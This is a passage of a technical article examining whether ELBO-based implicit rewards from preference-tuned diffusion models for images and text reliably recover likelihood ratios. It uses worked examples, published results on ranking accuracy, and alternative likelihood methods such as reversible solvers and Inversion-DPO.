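The ELBO-based implicit reward equals beta times the log-likelihood ratio only if tuning leaves the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood unchanged. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GenPO++*, express the error as a factor on the probability ratio. They work with robot policies, where the policy before an update plays the part of the base model:

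ELBO-based ratio = true ratio · exp(base gap − tuned gap)

If tuning changes the gap by 1, the estimated probability ratio is off by a factor of 2.7, too large if the gap narrows and too small if it widens.

### How the gaps can reverse a ranking

If tuning changes the gap by the same amount for every image, the error cancels in comparisons, as the prompt constant does. Rankings can go wrong when the change differs between images:

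| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Base model's gap | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Tuned model's gap | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| ELBO difference | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Tuning favoured image A, but the implicit reward puts image B first, even though all four ELBOs are valid lower bounds.

Training changes the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which uses the ELBO ratio to train robot policies, presents this as an advantage, because raising the ratio both raises the likelihood and narrows the gap. This advantage is limited to samples the developer wants more of. The gradient formula that Hu and colleagues derive implies that an update on an unwanted sample can widen the gap without making the sample less likely. Diffusion-DPO pushes down the ELBO of rejected images relative to preferred ones, so a rejected image could end up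 with a low implicit reward even though the tuned model generates it as often as before.

Upper bounds would show how large the error could be. For example, if the base model's log-likelihood for an image lies between −110 and −95 and the tuned model's lies between −106 and −93, the log-ratio lies between −11 and 17, so it could be positive or negative. According to *DiPOD* (2026), the usual upper bound is itself intractable for diffusion models and has to be approximated.

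### When the bound is exact

The gap between the bound and the model's log-likelihood measures how far the paths made by adding noise to an image differ from the paths the model would take to generate it. In continuous time, the two match exactly if, at every noise level, the network outputs the score of the model's own noised samples, and if noising ends in the same Gaussian from which the sampler starts. Neither condition involves the training data, so a model can fit the data badly and still have no gap.

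Ordinary training fits every noise level to noised versions of the same dataset, so an accurate base model should come close to meeting the condition. Preference tuning can break it. Diffusion-DPO trains on one random noise level at a time, and its loss doesn't keep the changes at different levels consistent with one distribution. Developers may also train some levels more than others.

In the earlier linear example, the base distribution is N(0, 1), the reward is 3x and beta = 2, so ideal tuning adds 1.5·sqrt(a) to the score at every noise level. Suppose that tuning instead adds twice that amount where a is below 0.5 and nothing at the cleaner levels. The stochastic sampler still generates exactly the right distribution, N(1.5, 1), but the score difference near zero noise is zero, so the reward can't be recovered there. The implicit reward, by contrast, comes out as 3x − 4.5 instead of 3x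 − 2.25, so the gap only shifts it by a constant.

The gap can also vary between samples. Suppose that tuning adds about 2.71 − x to the score where a is above 0.5 and leaves the noisier levels unchanged. The true log-ratio of the generated distributions then peaks at x = 2.00, but the ELBO difference peaks at 2.11. A sample at 1.8 has a true log-ratio of 1.58 and one at 2.3 has 1.54, but their ELBO differences are 1.14 and 1.19, so the ELBO difference ranks them in the wrong order. The errors are small here, but they can add up over the thousands of coordinates in an image.

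Even an exact bound might not describe the sampler used to generate images. Kang and colleagues evaluated their models with 50 denoising steps and a guidance scale of 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The implicit reward compares the models without guidance, so it may not match the change in the images people see.

### Noise from drawing too few levels

More draws can reduce the random error in an ELBO estimate, but they have no effect on the gaps.

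*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends estimating from a single noise level rather than the full set because it is simpler and takes less compute. This is reasonable for training, where random errors average out over many images, but scoring a single image requires more draws.

The linear example shows how unreliable a single draw can be. Take the samples x = 0 and x = 1, of which the second has the higher reward, and assume that both networks are perfect. With one independent draw of noise per sample, the results are:

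| Noise level | Average difference in per-level reward | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.99 | 0.03 | 53% |
| a = 0.5 | 0.75 | 76% |
| a = 0.1 | 0.27 | 98% |

Even a perfect pair of models can therefore rank samples with close to chance accuracy. The size of the reward is also a poor guide to its reliability, since the difference at a = 0.1 is much smaller than at a = 0.5 but ranks the samples correctly far more often. Adding the same noise to both samples, as Lai and colleagues do, avoids the problem in this example.

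Comparing images at the same noise level also matters, because Kang and colleagues found that the typical size of the reward varies strongly across levels. If an auditor scored one image at a higher noise level than another, the difference in reward might reflect the levels more than the images.

Kang and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance in training by giving noisier levels more draws and more weight, with mixed results. The extra draws alone lowered the average win rate over Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 67.8%. Letting the reference model move raised it to 76.8%, and adding both corrections raised it another 2 points, to 78.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the moving reference.

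### How well implicit rewards predict people's choices

Kang and colleagues also tested tuned models as judges. They took 5,000 random image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set and counted how often the per-level reward was higher for the image people preferred. The table lists this accuracy alongside how often, on average, five automatic scorers preferred each model's own images to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. DSPO is a preference method based on score matching.

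| Model | Implicit reward accuracy | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 48.26% | 67.10% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released model | 50.68% | 76.46% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 50.72% | 76.75% |
| DSPO | 51.30% | 76.92% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 60.12% | 78.83% |

With 5,000 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points. Three of the models are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the released Diffusion-DPO model did slightly worse than guessing. Only the improved method clearly beat chance, and it chose the wrong image in two of every five pairs.

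Kang and colleagues don't state how many noise draws they used per image. If they used only one, sampling noise may have hidden much of what the models had learned. Suppose the noise in a pair's margin has a standard deviation four times the margin. A single draw would then be right 60% of the time, and an average over 64 independent draws 98% of the time. Repeating the test with more draws would show how much of the error comes from sampling. Any remaining error could come from the gaps, the tuning or inconsistent human choices.

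The table also omits the plain Diffusion-DPO model that Kang and colleagues trained themselves, which had a higher win rate than the released one. Some of the 12-point difference between the two Diffusion-DPO rows may therefore come from differences in the training runs.

A model can evidently generate better images without an implicit reward that can judge them. In the model tuned only on preferred images, for example, training raised the likelihood of images that resemble the preferred ones. But the two images in a pair share a prompt and often look alike, so the likelihood of both can rise by similar amounts.

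Li and colleagues, who introduced Linear-DPO, plot implicit accuracy during training and find that the usual loss separates the pairs quickly. This doesn't show that the reward works on new images, because a model can memorize its training pairs.

Dedicated reward models probably predict people's preferences better than the implicit reward does. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which introduced the original version of the dataset, trained a model, PickScore, to predict people's choices. PickScore beat human experts, who scored 68.0, while random guessing scored 56.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kang and colleagues, because the *Pick-a-Pic* metric allows for ties. The experts' modest score also suggests that no person or model could come close to 100%. The experts saw only the prompt and the images, and didn't know what the original users had in mind.

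Agreeing with people is different from recovering a known reward, because two rewards that each match human choices on 60% of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 80% of them. Comparing the implicit reward with a known scorer would be a sharper test here too. The D3PO experiments already generated preferences from such scorers, so suitable models would not be hard to make.

### Other ways to get the likelihood ratio

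Speed gives developers a strong reason to keep using the ELBO. According to Passaro and colleagues, methods that use it reportedly train up to about 50 times faster than methods that follow the denoising steps, with similar rewards and image quality. An auditor who only needs to score a few thousand images once can use a slower method.

Deterministic samplers follow an equation called the probability-flow ODE. Running it backwards from an image recovers the starting noise. The image's log-likelihood is the log-density of that noise plus a correction for how much the sampler stretched or squeezed the space around the path. This correction comes from the divergence of the learned field.

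Computing the divergence exactly takes one backward pass through the network per coordinate at each step. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16,384 coordinates and 50 steps, that is about 820,000 passes per image for each model. A common shortcut estimates the divergence from random vectors, with as little as one backward pass per step, but it brings back sampling noise. An ELBO estimate with 50 draws takes 50 forward passes.

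The resulting likelihood is exact only for the deterministic sampler. If the network isn't the score of its own noised outputs, the stochastic sampler generates a different distribution. In the linear example where tuning changed only the noisier levels, the stochastic sampler produces a mean of 1.5 and the deterministic one 2.12. A reward recovered from the deterministic sampler's likelihood would rise by 4.24 per unit of x, instead of 3 for the stochastic sampler. An auditor should use the likelihood of whichever sampler people run.

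**Reversible solvers.** Hu and colleagues avoid the divergence by changing the sampler. Each step computes the next state from the current state, the previous state and the network's velocity at the current state:

x_next = (1−σ)·x_now + σ·x_previous + (1+σ)·Δ·velocity(x_now)

Here Δ is the step size and σ is a fixed number, 0.75 in their simulated control tasks. Given x_next and x_now, we can evaluate the network at x_now and solve for x_previous exactly. The step also changes volumes by a factor that depends only on σ. That factor is the same for both models and cancels in the ratio, so we only need to compare the densities of the two recovered starting points.

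This takes about as much computation as generating the sample again with each model. The ratio applies to the last two states together, but someone with only the finished image doesn't know the earlier state. Hu and colleagues prove that averaging the ratio over the possible earlier states gives the ratio for the final sample. Their method also requires this particular solver, and their simulated tasks used only five to eight steps. Over many steps, repeatedly dividing by σ could magnify rounding errors, since 50 divisions by σ = 0.75 multiply a number by nearly 2 million.

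**Inverted paths.** *Inversion-DPO* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the path-based loss but replaces the added-noise paths with deterministic ones that run backwards from each image. Each backward step needs the noise prediction at a noisier point that the program hasn't reached yet. The program uses the prediction at the current point instead, assuming that neighbouring predictions are nearly equal. This approximation is most accurate with many small steps. The paper reports that training converges more than twice as fast as with the baseline.

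The method has a serious weakness as a way to recover a reward. Its derivation assumes that the tuned model would take exactly the inverted steps, which makes the log path ratio proportional to the sum of ‖D‖² over the steps, where D is again the difference between the two networks' noise predictions. This sum measures how much tuning changed the predictions but not whether it favoured the image. In the linear example with ideal tuning, D doesn't depend on x, so every sample would get the same reward. The paper's diagram takes the paths from the reference model instead. By the same reasoning, that would only give the sum a minus sign, and it still wouldn't measure whether tuning favoured the image.

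The missing information is in the starting noise. With deterministic samplers, the base model generates x from the noise x, and the ideally tuned model generates it from the noise x − 1.5. The log-densities of these two starting points differ by 1.5x − 1.125, which is the exact log-ratio. Inversion-DPO uses the same path for both models, so this difference disappears.

Rhodes and colleagues estimate density ratios with chains of classifiers, which are trained only on finished samples. The method doesn't use the ELBO, so the gaps between the ELBO and the log-likelihood don't affect it, and the samples already reflect any guidance and the number of sampling steps. However, it needs many samples from both models and a new round of training, and errors can build up along the chain.

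### Diffusion language models

Some language models also generate text by diffusion. Noising replaces more and more of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) with a mask symbol, and the network learns to predict the masked tokens. *LLaDA2.0* applied its ELBO-based DPO loss to models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters, using 1.5 million preference pairs, a beta of 0.1 and one random draw per ELBO estimate.

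*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the noise that ELBO estimates add. The loss depends on a margin, which is the preferred text's ELBO difference minus the rejected text's, all multiplied by beta. Random errors in the margin average to zero, but they still bias the estimated loss because the loss is curved. Zhu and colleagues prove that this bias is no larger than the margin's average standard deviation. They then tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 350,000 pairs with different sampling schemes.

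| Masking levels × draws per level | Same draws for both models | Variance of the margin | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 80.1 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 81.4 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 82.3 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 82.8 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 83.3 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2,183.7 | 82.0 |

Spreading four draws over four masking levels worked better than taking all four at one level. Using the same masks for the tuned and reference models cut the variance by a factor of about 1,000 without extra computation. The drop from 44.0 to 1.0 is larger than the eightfold drop expected in theory from eight draws, perhaps because each scheme produced a different tuned model.

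A variance of 44.0 means a standard deviation of 6.6 in log-odds. If the true margin were 2 and the errors were Gaussian, one draw would rank the two texts correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 98% at a variance of 1.0. Yet the model trained without shared draws scored only 0.8 points lower on GSM8K than the one trained with them, and it scored higher on one alignment benchmark. A sampling scheme can therefore be good enough for training but too noisy for scoring individual texts.

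Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that it is negligible for a well-trained model in continuous time. *GDSD* (2026) says it is not negligible and can cause large errors in likelihood ratios, and proposes a training method that doesn't use likelihoods. Fine-tuning may also widen the gap in a model that was accurate beforehand.

In continuous time, a text diffusion model reveals one token at a time in random order, and the ELBO averages the text's log-probability over all orders. Suppose that a two-word text has probability 0.20 if the model fills in the first word first and 0.05 if it starts with the second. The model generates the text with probability 0.125, whose logarithm is −2.08. The ELBO is the average of the two logarithms, −2.30, so the gap is 0.22. The gap would be zero if both orders gave the same probability. Tuning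 can change the gap by scaling the two probabilities by different factors.

In practice, these models rarely fill in tokens in random order. *LLaDA2.0* generates text in blocks and first accepts the tokens whose probability exceeds a threshold. *GDSD* points out that such decoders don't sample from the distribution used in training, so even a better ELBO estimate would describe a different way of generating text from the one used in practice.

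Other shortcuts are cruder. The d1 method, for example, estimates each token's probability from the prompt alone, ignoring the tokens already revealed. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFFPO* that the gap between these estimates and the true probabilities grows steadily during decoding. They reduce it by also conditioning the estimates for later tokens on one partly revealed version of the text from a random step.
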